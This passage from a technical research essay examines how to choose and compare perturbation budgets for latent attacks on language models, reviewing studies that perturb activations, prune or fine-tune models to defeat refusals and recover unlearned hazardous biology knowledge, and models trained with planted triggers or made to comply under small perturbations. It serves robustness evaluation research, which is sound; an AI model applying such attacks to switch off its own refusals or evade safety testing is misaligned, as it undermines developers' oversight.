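Fort's relation does not contain ε, because he set no limit on the size of the perturbation and left size-limited attacks to future work. It shows that an attacker gains power by perturbing more positions and more coordinates, but not how small a perturbation can be and still force the output. A budget of 6 percent of the activation norm could be well below that size or well above it.

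Fort's random targets suggest a control. A researcher would find the smallest ε at which the search produces the harmful opening and compare it with the smallest ε that produces unrelated phrases of the same length. The unrelated phrases should be about as likely as the harmful opening in the unperturbed model, since likely text is easier to force. If the harmful opening requires a much smaller ε, the model is unusually close to complying. If both require the same ε, the result mostly reflects the strength of the attack.

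### What a shared perturbation can prove

A universal perturbation, which has to work on every prompt, is less able to force any particular output because the number of prompts, n, is in the denominator of Fort's relation. Che and colleagues made all their attacks universal for this reason, and they cite Fort's work as an example of the forcing they wanted to exclude.

However, sharing a perturbation across questions does not rule out forcing. Che and colleagues fitted their attacks on 64 held-out multiple-choice questions, perturbing an opening line of about a dozen tokens. If Fort's relation extends to their model, Llama 3 8B, the model's width of 4,096 and a typical 20 coordinates per forced token imply a κ of about 200. The attacker could then force 200 × 12 / 64, or about 38 tokens per question, and a multiple-choice answer needs only one. This extrapolation goes well beyond the eight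 contexts Fort tested and ignores the limit on perturbation size, but it suggests that a shared perturbation could store the answers to the questions used in the search. The safeguard is to score the model on questions that were not used in the search.

That safeguard is strong for knowledge, but refusal is harder to test this way because the attacker wants the model to comply with every prompt. A perturbation that encodes one general instruction to comply also works on requests that the search never used. Success on new requests shows that the model can produce the harmful content and that the same internal change switches off its refusals across requests. It doesn't show that the model was inclined to comply without the perturbation.

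Even so, a shared perturbation is better evidence than one fitted to each prompt, which could succeed for a different accidental reason each time. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal attacks may also be easier to interpret, because they would act on the main mechanisms behind a model's bad outputs.

### Whether latent attacks predict failures from inputs

Che and colleagues ran the most direct test of prediction. They used eight *unlearning* methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks and scored each attack by how much it raised accuracy on a biology test.

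Five attacks changed only the input text. Two used gradients to choose tokens, one used a beam search, one had another language model write the text, and one was a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. One perturbed its embeddings, one perturbed its activations at layer 5, one deleted 15 percent of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, one on harmless text and the other two on biology papers.

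Tampering exposed much more knowledge than prompts did. The method with the best overall score reduced accuracy on the biology test from 70 to 26 percent. The best input attack raised accuracy only to 28 percent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66, so a tester who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Che and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the results of 11 attacks against each model, giving more weight to the models with better unlearning. Three components explained 89 percent of the variation, so three numbers per model nearly determine how it fares under all 11 attacks. This suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses. However, the success rates of the input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so several of these attacks gave close to duplicate results. The tampering attacks generally correlated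 more weakly with the input attacks and with each other. The 89 percent figure is therefore little evidence of whether the latent attack in particular predicts anything.

**Prediction for unlearning.** The success of the latent attack correlated positively with that of the best input attack on the same model, with a p-value near zero. The success of the embedding attack, pruning and harmless fine-tuning also correlated with that of input attacks. Che and colleagues treat the p-values only as a rough guide because the 65 models are not independent. Eight versions from one training run resemble each other, so together the models provide less evidence than 65 independent ones would.

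The UK AI Security Institute provided a harder test, a private input attack that most of the research team could not see. The correlations were weaker, and Che and colleagues single out only pruning and harmless fine-tuning as still clearly predictive. The same two stood out when the team tried to predict results on a different biology test. The latent attack was thus most predictive for the input attacks that the team had chosen itself.

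Che and colleagues also checked whether tampering results improve a forecast of the worst input attack. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering attacks raised the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. Each of the five best three-attack combinations they list includes at least one tampering attack. Two include the embedding attack, and none includes the latent attack at layer 5.

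Fine-tuning gave better upper estimates of what prompts can do than this latent attack did. The stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack in 64 of 65 models, and in 60 of 65 for the private attack.

The second experiment is closer to a test of disposition. Che and colleagues used nine public variants of Llama 3 8B Instruct, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one uncensored. Three components explained 96 percent of the variation, but this is less impressive than it sounds, since nine models can vary in at most eight independent ways. They found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and the five input attacks, which they attribute to the small sample. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to reach the usual significance threshold, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

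Tampering results did correlate with Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. The uncensored model may account for part of this. It complies from the start, so no attack can raise its compliance much, and one such point among nine can make two attacks appear related. The evidence that latent attacks predict input failures is therefore fairly good for hidden knowledge but weak for refusal.

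The study's appendix lists learning rates, step counts and sample sizes for each fine-tuning attack. For the latent attack, it lists the norm (L2), the layer and the perturbed text, but no value of ε and no sweep. The correlation must depend on ε. With a very small ε, every model would score near zero, and with a very large one, the attack could make every model produce nonsense. Predictions would be best somewhere in between, but readers can't tell whether the study's ε was near that point. The study supports the general idea that latent attacks can be predictive, but it doesn't justify any particular budget.

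Later work has not filled this gap. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with nine attacks and ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model to find its most damaging settings. They used a single setting throughout for their one attack on internal representations, which optimizes 20 extra vectors in the prompt, because each run required seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack. This attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, possibly because its settings were not tuned.

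They state no limit on the size of those vectors, but the search settings imply one. The attack takes 100 steps of size 0.001, using only the sign of the gradient. If the step size stays constant, no coordinate can move by more than 0.1, which is the L∞ budget. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, each vector can then have an L2 length of up to 6.4. Doubling the number of steps to make the search more thorough would also double the budget.

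### Calibrating a budget against real inputs

In the engineering tests that inspired Che and colleagues, a builder can choose twice the expected load because both loads are in the same unit. Nobody knows what ε corresponds to the strongest jailbreak a model will meet, so a tester cannot yet say whether a given budget is an overload or by how much. Finding out would take an experiment of roughly this form:

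1. Collect many models that differ in the disposition under test, from several model families and training methods.
2. Attack each with a wide range of real inputs and record its worst behavior.
3. Run the same latent attack on each model at many values of ε.
4. Find the ε at which the latent results best predict the worst behavior from inputs.
5. Check that ε on models and input attacks that played no part in choosing it.

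Che and colleagues did something like the last step when they combined attacks into forecasts. They held out all the models from one unlearning method at a time, fitted the forecast to the rest, and tested it on the held-out models. The refusal experiment would need far more than nine models for this to work.

Researchers could use the same experiment to choose between the units in the earlier sections. If a single fraction of the activation norm predicted input failures across all the models better than a single whitened distance or KL value, that would be a practical reason to prefer the norm fraction. Sceptics could accept that unit without agreeing that it has any deeper meaning.

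Calibrating ε against input attacks is difficult because they reveal only the failures that someone has found. If a model fails under perturbation but withstands every prompt tried, the result could be a false alarm, or an untried prompt could cause the failure. The experiment would count both cases as errors and so favor a smaller ε, even though catching failures from unknown prompts is the main reason to perturb activations.

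Planted triggers partly get around this problem, because whoever plants one knows that some input causes the failure, even if the tester cannot find it. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully when given a secret string. Without using the strings, they attacked the models' activations and trained the models to resist. For one of the strings, a safety score for the model's replies rose from −6.95 to 2.78, compared with −1.27 after the same training without the attacks. The attacks evidently produced internal states close enough to the trigger's for the training to carry over. Researchers could use such models to find the smallest ε that exposes the planted behavior, but a planted failure may be easier or harder to reach than one that arose by itself.

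Real inputs also can't calibrate a test for internal states that no input produces. Casper and colleagues consider such states useful because they may expose a weakness that a different, untested input could reach. No collection of prompts can confirm or refute that a particular state does this. The question hardly arises for models with public weights, where the limit is whatever the attacker can do without ruining the model. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B for maximum harmfulness without any limit cut its score on a knowledge test from 59 to 18 percent, so they set the limit at a 10 percent relative loss on that test. They chose 10 percent by judgment, and harmfulness rose further when they allowed 20 percent.

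## Whether one budget is fair to different models

A tester studying one model can set the budget by judgment, as Hossain and colleagues did. Ranking two models is harder because the budget must also be equally demanding for both. If ε = 6 is a mild perturbation for one model and a severe one for another, the first may pass and the second fail even though their refusals are equally firm.

### How much models differ in scale

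A single budget in raw units is far from fair to different models. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the lengths of sentiment-steering vectors in Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, whose activations have similar widths. The lengths differ by three orders of magnitude between models, and the longest vectors reach about 1,150 in Qwen but about 24 in Llama. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that, for one steering method, Llama 3.2 3B needed coefficients more than 20 times smaller than two other models did.

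Dividing by the activation norm removes most of this difference. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models toward or away from refusal at many strengths and fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results. The curve's midpoint is the coefficient that produces half the full effect. In six usable sets from five models, the midpoint in ordinary chat ranged from 4.8 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2,320 in Gemma 3 12B, a 479-fold spread. Dividing each midpoint by the model's activation norm reduced the spread to 21.7-fold, still above the 10-fold limit Pinto had set in advance.

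The first four models met that limit, and the spread exceeded it only when Pinto added Gemma. Without Gemma, the raw midpoints span a factor of 6.8 and the normalized ones a factor of 2.68. A much smaller spread would be surprising, since within Qwen2.5 7B alone the coefficient for raising refusal was almost twice the one for lowering it. Relative strength worked well for the first four models, but nothing in their results indicated how different Gemma would be.

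### An apparent trend with model size

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen tested whether larger models are easier to steer, using 17 models from five developers with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To push a model toward a concept such as Paris, they used a vector equal to the average activation on sentences about the concept minus the average on neutral sentences.

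The first procedure, which was uncorrected, used the raw vector, one raw coefficient and one relative depth for every model, and scored the probability of the target word as the next token. In the Qwen3 series, the effect rose steadily with model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as if steerability emerged with scale. But the norms of the injected vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size, so some models received more than twice the relative push of others.

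Wu and colleagues then corrected three things:

- **Units.** They set the length of each push as a fraction of the activation norm.
- **Readout.** They scored how much the push favored words for the target over words for a matched control, such as Tokyo for Paris. They also checked that the control's vector had the opposite effect and that random vectors had none.
- **Operating point.** They chose the layer and strength on some concepts and scored the model on others.

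With all three corrections, steering worked at every size. Across the five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The trend is not significant, but a moderate rise remains possible. At the upper end of the interval, the effect would grow by 3.3 from the smallest model to the largest, more than a quarter of the average effect of about 12.

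The true uncertainty is larger still, because the interval comes from resampling the 24 concepts and not the models, which leaves out variation between training runs. In order of model size, the five effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression on these numbers gives nearly the same slope, but its interval runs from about −3.7 to 4.3. Five models are too few to tell whether steerability rises, falls or stays level with size.

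Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the three choices removes the apparent trend. They tested the four combinations of raw or normalized units with a fixed or selected operating point, and found no significant trend in any of them. However, all four used the corrected readout, including the one with raw units and a fixed operating point. The experiment therefore shows that correcting only the readout is enough, but not that correcting only the units or only the operating point would be.

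The estimated slope did not shrink either. It was 0.22 (−0.02 to 0.62) with raw units and a fixed operating point, and 0.31 (−2.87 to 4.05) with both corrected. Raw units alone are also unlikely to have caused the steady rise, since a relative push that varies without a pattern should scatter the results. Raw units are still a poor basis for comparing models.

Selecting the operating point separately for each model also changes what the test measures. With a fixed layer and a push of one activation norm, the share of concepts that passed all the checks varied widely across Qwen3 models of increasing size (0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25). The share varied less when the operating point was selected for each model (0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75). But these scores measure how well each model can be steered at the strength that suits it best, while someone testing refusals usually wants to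 know how small a push is enough.

Among the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the effect ranged from 7.0 in Ministral to 21.0 in Gemma 2, but we can't infer from this whether Gemma needs a smaller push. The score also doesn't require coherent text. In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a Paris vector at 0.2 of the norm moved a story to a Parisian street, while at 0.35 the model just repeated "Parisian". The 0.2 strength was below 0.25, the lowest available for selection.

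Wu and colleagues themselves warn that dividing by the norm "does not guarantee equal functional dose across models", and Pinto's results for Gemma support this. The warning is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that a fraction of the norm means the same in every model.

### The same relative budget in three families

Jiang and colleagues modified Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B to refuse harmful requests normally but comply under a small perturbation. They ran the same optimized attack on the modified and unmodified models at the middle layer, with a budget of 6 percent of the activation norm. The first two rows of the table give success rates on 100 harmful requests. The third gives the average number of fine-tuning steps on harmful examples before the model complied with 80 percent of requests.

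| Measurement | Gemma, unmodified | Gemma, modified | Llama, unmodified | Llama, modified | Qwen, unmodified | Qwen, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized attack | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
| Random control | 1% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning steps | 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Random perturbations, used as a control, succeeded slightly less often on the modified models than on the originals, so the modified models are not simply fragile. The attack must have found particular directions that the training had made dangerous.

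Jiang and colleagues also checked whether ordinary input could exploit the weakness in Llama. They searched for a string of 20 tokens that would make the model comply when added to a harmful request. This worked on 52 percent of 25 requests for the modified model and 16 percent for the original. The search took a median of 21 steps to produce the target opening on the modified model, compared with 166 on the original. The model that was easier to break by attacking its activations was therefore also easier to break with text, though the test covered only one pair of models.

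They also audited five released models on 60 harmful requests each. Four had safety training, including a version of Llama 3 8B whose internal representations had also been hardened (RR). The fifth, Dolphin, is a Llama 3 variant with its safety behavior removed. They steered each model along its own direction from harmful to harmless requests, again at 6 percent of the norm.

| Model | No perturbation | Optimized attack | Random control | Steering vector | Random direction |
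|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin 2.9 | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Attack success alone can exaggerate a model's weakness, because the model may comply with some requests without the attack. The attack succeeded on 23 percent of requests in Qwen, against 2 percent in Gemma and Llama, but Qwen complied with 15 percent without any perturbation, and the attack did not significantly beat its random control. Only the steering result in Qwen was significantly above its control, with 16 successes against 8. That control was a single random direction, so another might have come closer. Dolphin's 92 percent success rate is also little evidence of the attack's effect, because Dolphin complied with 87 percent of requests under a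 random perturbation.

### The Latent Vulnerability Score as a unit

Jiang and colleagues also propose a single number for how much safety a model loses per unit of perturbation. If S is a harmlessness score from a separate reward model, y the normal reply and y′ the reply under perturbation, the *Latent Vulnerability Score* for one prompt is

LVS = max(S(y) − S(y′), 0) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖₂) + 0.0001)

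The score for a model at a given layer is the median over prompts. The score divides by the size of the perturbation, but this doesn't make results comparable between studies that used different budgets, for several reasons.

**The score depends on activation scale.** Suppose the engineer from the earlier example makes all activations ten times as long without changing the model's behavior. A perturbation of length 10 then has to be lengthened to 100 to have the same effect. The score's denominator rises from 2.4 to 4.6, so the score falls by almost half. If the original length was 0.1, the score falls by a factor of seven.

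**The score depends on prompt length.** ‖δ‖₂ grows with the number of tokens. With a push of length 2 at each token, ‖δ‖₂ is 10 for a prompt of 25 tokens and 20 for a prompt of 100. The same loss of harmlessness then gives the longer prompt a score 21 percent lower. This matters little within the study, where all models received the same requests, but it would distort a comparison with a study that used longer requests.

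The score is near zero for a model that is already harmful, because the model has no harmlessness left to lose. A low score can therefore mean either that a model is robust or that it behaves harmfully without any perturbation. To tell these cases apart, Jiang and colleagues read the score together with the model's normal behavior.

The median score can miss failures on a minority of prompts, because it is zero if the perturbation lowers harmlessness on fewer than half of them. At a late layer of the modified Qwen, the score was 0.000, although a separate classifier judged a quarter of the replies harmful.

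The score can also mislead when used to compare layers. In the modified Llama and Qwen, it peaks at the embedding layer, before the first transformer block, with values of 25.4 and 20.5. In Gemma it stays below 1 there. Jiang and colleagues call these peaks an artifact of embedding scale. When activations are very short, the permitted perturbation is too, which brings the score's denominator close to zero and inflates the score. A loss of 0.5 in harmlessness gives a score of about 25 if the perturbation has length 0.02, but 0.46 if it has length 2. A tester who used this score to find the most vulnerable layer in the modified Llama or Qwen would pick the embedding layer merely because its activations are short.

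Around the middle layer, the score is higher for the modified model than for the original in each family, as intended. With an L∞ budget of 0.001 times the largest coordinate, it was 0.22 for the original Gemma and 0.56 for the modified one, 0.23 and 0.71 for Llama, and 0.08 and 0.22 for Qwen. In the last layers the score falls toward zero, probably because too little computation remains to redirect the reply.

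The same numbers are misleading when used to compare models from different families. The original Qwen has the lowest score of the six models, although the attack in the table succeeded on it far more often than on the other two originals. The modified Qwen and the original Gemma have the same score, but the attack's success rate was 82 percent on the modified Qwen and 3 percent on the original Gemma. Part of the discrepancy may come from the different attacks, since the score uses the L∞ budget and the table uses an L2 budget. Jiang and colleagues advise against comparing absolute scores between architectures.

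### Comparing a model with its own modified version

The same caution applies to the other measurements, which rank the models differently. The original Qwen is the weakest of the three unmodified models under the optimized attack, but it took the most fine-tuning to break. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on a different set of harmful examples, Llama broke first. Among the modified models, Gemma had the lowest success rate under the L2 budget (54 percent) but the highest median rate in a sweep over layers with L∞ budgets (79 percent, compared with 46 for Llama and 25 for Qwen).

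Within each family, by contrast, the modified model did worse than its original under both attacks, after both kinds of fine-tuning and on the vulnerability score, although the difference in score was not statistically clear for Qwen. This consistency is expected, because two versions of a model have the same width, depth and tokenizer, and usually similar activation norms. If a budget is too large for that architecture, it is too large for both versions, so the comparison between them is still fair. Comparisons between families may not be, because the same budget can affect them differently. A random push of 24 percent of the norm made the modified Qwen comply with up to 92 percent of requests, but had no such effect on the modified Gemma or Llama.

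Training can still change the scale of a model's activations, so a researcher should measure the activation norms of both versions and run random controls on both. If the norms differ, a raw budget and a relative budget may give different answers even within a pair.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which compares steering directions within a model, also sets a separate budget for each model and concept, based on the side effect a reference vector produces. Its finding about which directions steer best held at budgets from a quarter to four times the original.

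Steering methods also work better in some model families than in others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Several families showed no improvement or got worse, even after extensive tuning, which for function vectors covered every layer and multipliers from 0.5 to 64. If a model does not respond to a steering vector at any strength, it may be robust, or the method's assumptions may be wrong for that model. Comparing two versions of the same model largely avoids this ambiguity, provided the method works on that model.

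The drawback of within-family comparisons is their narrower use. A developer with checkpoints from before and after a training stage can use them to find out whether that stage weakened the model's refusals, but a customer cannot use them to choose between Gemma and Qwen. Even the size of the change is hard to compare between families, because the ranking depends on the measure. The modification weakened Qwen the least when measured by the increase in attack success (51, 77 and 34 percentage points), but Gemma the least when measured by the ratio of vulnerability scores (2.5, 3.1 and 2.8).

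### When success curves cross

Even with a perfectly fair unit, the ranking of two models can depend on the budget, as noted earlier. To see where it changes, suppose a researcher finds, for each of ten harmful requests, the smallest relative strength at which an attack succeeds:

- Model A: 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.13, 0.18, 0.22, 0.30, 0.40
- Model B: 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11

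The success rate at any budget is the share of requests whose value is no larger than that budget.

| Budget | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.06 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.07 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 70% | 100% |

A tester using a budget of 0.06 would call B safer, while one using 0.07 would call A safer, and each would be right at the budget they tested. They disagree because A has a few very weak spots but is otherwise robust, while B withstands all small perturbations and then fails almost everywhere at about the same perturbation size.

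The choice of unit can change where the curves cross. If A's activations have length 100 and B's have length 200, the same failures occur at raw lengths of 1 to 40 in A and 10 to 22 in B. The curves then cross between raw lengths of 14 and 16, which correspond to relative lengths of 0.14 to 0.16 for A but 0.07 to 0.08 for B. The unit can also change which model looks more robust. A has the higher median in relative units (0.11 versus 0.075), but B has the higher median in raw units (15 versus 11).

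Such a change of unit shifts each model's curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. If two versions of a model have equal norms, their curves shift by the same distance, so their ranking at a given point on the curves stays the same. Whitening and KL budgets differ because they also change which directions use less of the attacker's budget.

In practice, the ranking of models can change with the budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared four defenses for image classifiers. Standard adversarial training had the lowest error of the four when the attacker could change each pixel by 1 level out of 255, the third lowest at 4 levels and the highest at 8. They also proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers for which the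 first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and less robust at every budget on the other. Testing a few budgets therefore cannot guarantee how models rank at the budgets in between.

Pinto compared the effects of steering the same language model in ordinary chat and as an agent that uses tools. In all five cases that could be scored, the vector had a larger effect in the agent setting at some strengths and a smaller one at others. For OLMo 2 7B, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 3.9 to 0.6 across strengths. This suggests that which of two different models is affected more can also depend on the strength.

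### One point, a whole curve or the smallest failing budget

A success rate at one budget is easy to measure, and it is enough if the budget is a real limit on what an attacker can do. Otherwise, researchers can choose a budget that favors their results. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues surveyed, 12 reported results for a single budget. They also found that the error of some defended classifiers started changing at a different rate near the budget used in training, which suggests that the defense had fitted that budget. A model trained against latent attacks with ε = 6 could likewise look strong at that budget but be weak just above it.

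Göpfert and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting the whole curve instead. For a given distance, the curve is

R(ε) = the share of inputs for which some perturbation of size at most ε causes a failure

R(ε) is the share of inputs whose smallest failing budget is at most ε, so this curve contains the same information as those budgets. A researcher can estimate the smallest failing budget for each prompt by bisection. If it lies between 0.01 and 0.64 of the norm, six runs of the attack, each at the geometric mean of the remaining range's endpoints, estimate it to within about 7 percent.

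The smallest successful perturbation found is only an upper limit, because a better search might find a smaller one. A model on which gradient search works poorly will therefore look more robust than it is. The true success rate can never fall as ε grows, since a larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one. If the measured rate falls, the search has missed successful perturbations at the larger ε.

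Steering at a fixed strength is different, because the vector must have exactly that length. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, the share of successful outputs first rose with strength and then fell as more outputs were oversteered. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* also predicts such reversals. The smallest effective coefficient still exists, but bisection may miss it, and a researcher who finds it still won't know at what strength the effect ends. A sweep over many strengths is therefore safer for steering.

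Different summaries of the curve can also give opposite comparisons. In one of Pinto's tests, OLMo 2 acting as an agent refused almost every request at a coefficient of 30 and almost none at 43, where nearly all its output was incoherent. The fitted midpoint was 37, past the useful range. The agent setting needed a coefficient 20.4 higher than ordinary chat when compared by fitted midpoint, but 3.6 lower when compared by the point where the measured effect first reached one half. Pinto excluded the case.

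The smallest budget over all requests has a different weakness: it can fall but never rise as the tester adds requests. A study with 1,000 requests will tend to report a lower number than a study with 24 on the same model. The budgets at which 10 and 50 percent of requests fail are more stable, and together they would reveal the difference between models A and B. Requests that the model complies with unperturbed should count as failures at a budget of zero, and requests that never fail should stay in the total, because dropping either group would bias the result.

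### What would settle the question

Researchers can rule out some units without studying any disposition. Raw length and the Latent Vulnerability Score fail the engineer's rescaling check, while relative strength passes it.

A unit that passes could still be unfair, as the case of Gemma 3 suggests. Extending the calibration experiment described earlier could test this. Researchers would train several versions of each model, from weak to strong refusal, and match versions from different families when they fail equally often under input attacks. When budgets are measured in a fair unit, matched versions should have nearly the same curves of latent failures.

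The experiment would need many model families. More prompts or more sizes of the same model cannot replace them, since adding one family widened Pinto's spread from 2.68 to 21.7. If the spread were still that wide with the best unit, a ranking across families could be trusted only where one model's failing budgets were more than about 22 times the other's.

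## Whether one budget means the same at different layers

Comparing a model with its own modified version removes most differences in architecture, but the tester still has to choose which layer to perturb. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* warns that the same raw coefficient can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Relative strength corrects for the growth of activations with depth, but not for how later layers transform the perturbation, which also depends on the layer where it is applied.

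### Why activations grow

The residual stream is a running sum, so it tends to get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the simplest case, in which each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction. The squared lengths add up, so the sum is about √L long after L layers. Another vector of length 1 would then hardly change it, so a later layer has to add a vector of length about √L to have much effect, which lengthens the sum further. If every layer adds a vector 0.3 times as long as the current activation and at right angles to it, the norm grows by 4.4 percent per layer, or about fourfold over 32 layers.

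*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that, across the layers it analyzed, the norm rose by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3 8B, but only 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B. The growth is also uneven. The paper gives a growth factor of 1.326 per layer for Qwen, which would produce the full 4.4-fold rise in just over five of the model's 36 layers. A tester therefore can't estimate a layer's norm by interpolating between the first and last layers analyzed.

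How much the residual stream's norm grows also depends on the architecture. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes a design that adds controlled updates at right angles to the stream. In one configuration, this made the norm about 120 times smaller than in the standard design.

A layer's average norm is also a better estimate of individual tokens' norms late in a model than early on. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the norm of the last prompt token varied least after the final layer in every model they tested.

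### Early and late pushes of equal length

Suppose the activation norm is 50 at an early layer and 220 at a late one. A push of length 6 at the early layer has a relative strength of 0.12 and turns the activation by up to 7 degrees. If the layers in between don't change the push, its length is still 6 at the late layer, but its relative strength is 0.027 and it turns the activation by less than 2 degrees.

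A push of length 6 added at the late layer also has a relative strength of 0.027 there. Under a raw budget, the early push affects the late layers as strongly as the late push does, and it also affects the layers in between. Under a relative budget of 0.12, the late push would have length 26, more than four times what remains of the early push.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied the same coefficients at different layers of Gemma 2 2B and measured accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test. Later layers generally gave better results, and large coefficients reduced accuracy at early layers. The paper attributes the differences to norm growth, but that is probably only part of the explanation if the norm grows as little as *Intrinsic Structure* found in the same model.

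### What the remaining layers do to a push

The *layer-to-layer Jacobian* J_k is the matrix of derivatives of the activation after layer k with respect to the activation before it. Since each layer adds its update to what it receives,

J_k = I + R_k

where the identity matrix I passes a push on unchanged and R_k describes how the push changes the layer's update. A small push δ added after layer ℓ reaches the end of a model with L layers as P_ℓδ, where P_ℓ = J_L ⋯ J_{ℓ+1}. If the push has relative strength η and points along the unit vector s, its relative strength at the end is

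η_end = η · (r_ℓ / r_L) · ‖P_ℓ s‖

where r_ℓ and r_L are the activation norms at the two places. The push keeps its relative strength only if the layers amplify it as much as they lengthen the activation.

With η = 0.06 and the norms of 50 and 220 from before, the push starts with length 3. If the later layers amplify it eightfold, it ends at a relative strength of 0.11. If they halve it, it ends at 0.007. The claim that relative strength means the same at every layer therefore holds for the input to the next layer but can fail by the end of the model.

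Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, slightly changed the embedding of one token in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and followed the difference through the layers. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. A Phi model with 3.8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In the middle layers, the difference was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial change. The initial changes were tiny, though, and a push as large as a typical budget may cross one of the boundaries described earlier, where the output changes abruptly.

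A perturbation can be too small to measure amplification reliably. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026), perturbations of size 0.1 grew most in the directions the Jacobian predicts and stayed suppressed in weak directions. But perturbations of size 10⁻¹⁰ grew by similar, very large factors in every direction because rounding errors dominated.

An early push passes through more layers, so it has more chances to grow. *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of transformer image classifiers, notes that the total amplification can't exceed the product of the remaining layers' largest amplification factors. If that factor is 1.05 at every layer, the limit is 3.2 over 24 layers but only 1.2 over four. A push reaches this limit only if each layer most amplifies the same direction as the layer before it. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) found that these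 directions matched little better than chance between neighboring layers, so the real amplification is probably well below the limit.

They computed exact Jacobians for three language models and summarized how unevenly P_ℓ treats different directions by its *effective rank*,

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th squared singular value in the total. If k directions shared all the amplification equally, the effective rank would be k. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 directions, it was about 436 for the last layer alone but 6.7 for the whole model.

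A random control can look weak merely because it misses the few sensitive directions, and this problem is worse at early layers. The largest share pᵢ is always at least one divided by the effective rank. A push that enters at the start therefore grows at least √(4,096/6.7), or about 25, times as much along the most amplified direction as along a typical random one. At the last layer, the minimum is 3 times. Some of the change in the final activation may not affect the predictions, but Wang and colleagues saw a similar trend when they measured sensitivity by the effect on GPT-2 Small's predictions.

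Later layers can also cancel part of a perturbation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the next layer removes about a fifth of what the previous one wrote. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

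When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. It fully cancelled some directions and reinforced a smaller set. The researchers suggest that this may explain why steering often needs large coefficients. The explanation is plausible for a push that resembles a layer's normal output, but a steering vector or an optimized attack may point in directions that the next layer doesn't correct.

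A push at a late layer has little computation left to pass through. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions relative to the residual stream drop sharply near the middle and stay small until the last few layers. Fernando and Guitchounts's Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this. The size of R_k relative to J_k fell from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth, so late layers pass on more of a push unchanged.

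A perturbation near the output can raise the probability of particular tokens, but it can hardly change how the model interprets the request. Its effect also depends on which tokens are perturbed. Information passes from earlier tokens to later ones only through attention, so an attack that perturbs only the prompt, after the last attention step, can directly change only the first token of the reply. That token may still matter, since a reply that opens with "Sure" is more likely to continue with compliance. A steering vector added at every token acts on each prediction of the reply, so perturbing the same late layer can look weak in one study and strong in another.

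### What the layer sweeps measured

Several studies have each applied one procedure at a series of layers. Their best layers differ, but they also used different perturbation budgets and measures of success.

| Study | Model | Limit on the push | Score | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
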